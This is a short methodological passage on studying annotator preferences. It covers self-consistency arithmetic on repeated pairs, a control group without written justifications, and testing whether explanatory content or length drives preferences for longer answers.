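If annotators make their more frequent choice on each pair with probability p = 0.65, they will agree with themselves on about 55% of repeated pairs. If they instead agree with themselves on 80%, p is about 0.89, so a criterion that predicts only 65% of their choices has probably missed something stable in their preferences. This assumes that every pair is equally easy to judge and that annotators don't remember their earlier answers. The repeats come weeks later to make remembering less likely.

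The group that gives no reasons is needed because asking for reasons can change a preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues told participants that submissions needed detailed justifications to be accepted, which may have affected some choices. If annotators prefer longer answers only when they have to write reasons, a criterion about length describes the annotation task better than it describes what users want.

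Annotators may choose longer answers when the extra text explains who qualifies for the deduction, but not when it repeats the main point. In that case, neither the accuracy criterion nor the length criterion, as written, explains their choices well. The next step would be to test "Prefer the answer that explains who qualifies" on a new set of rewrites.
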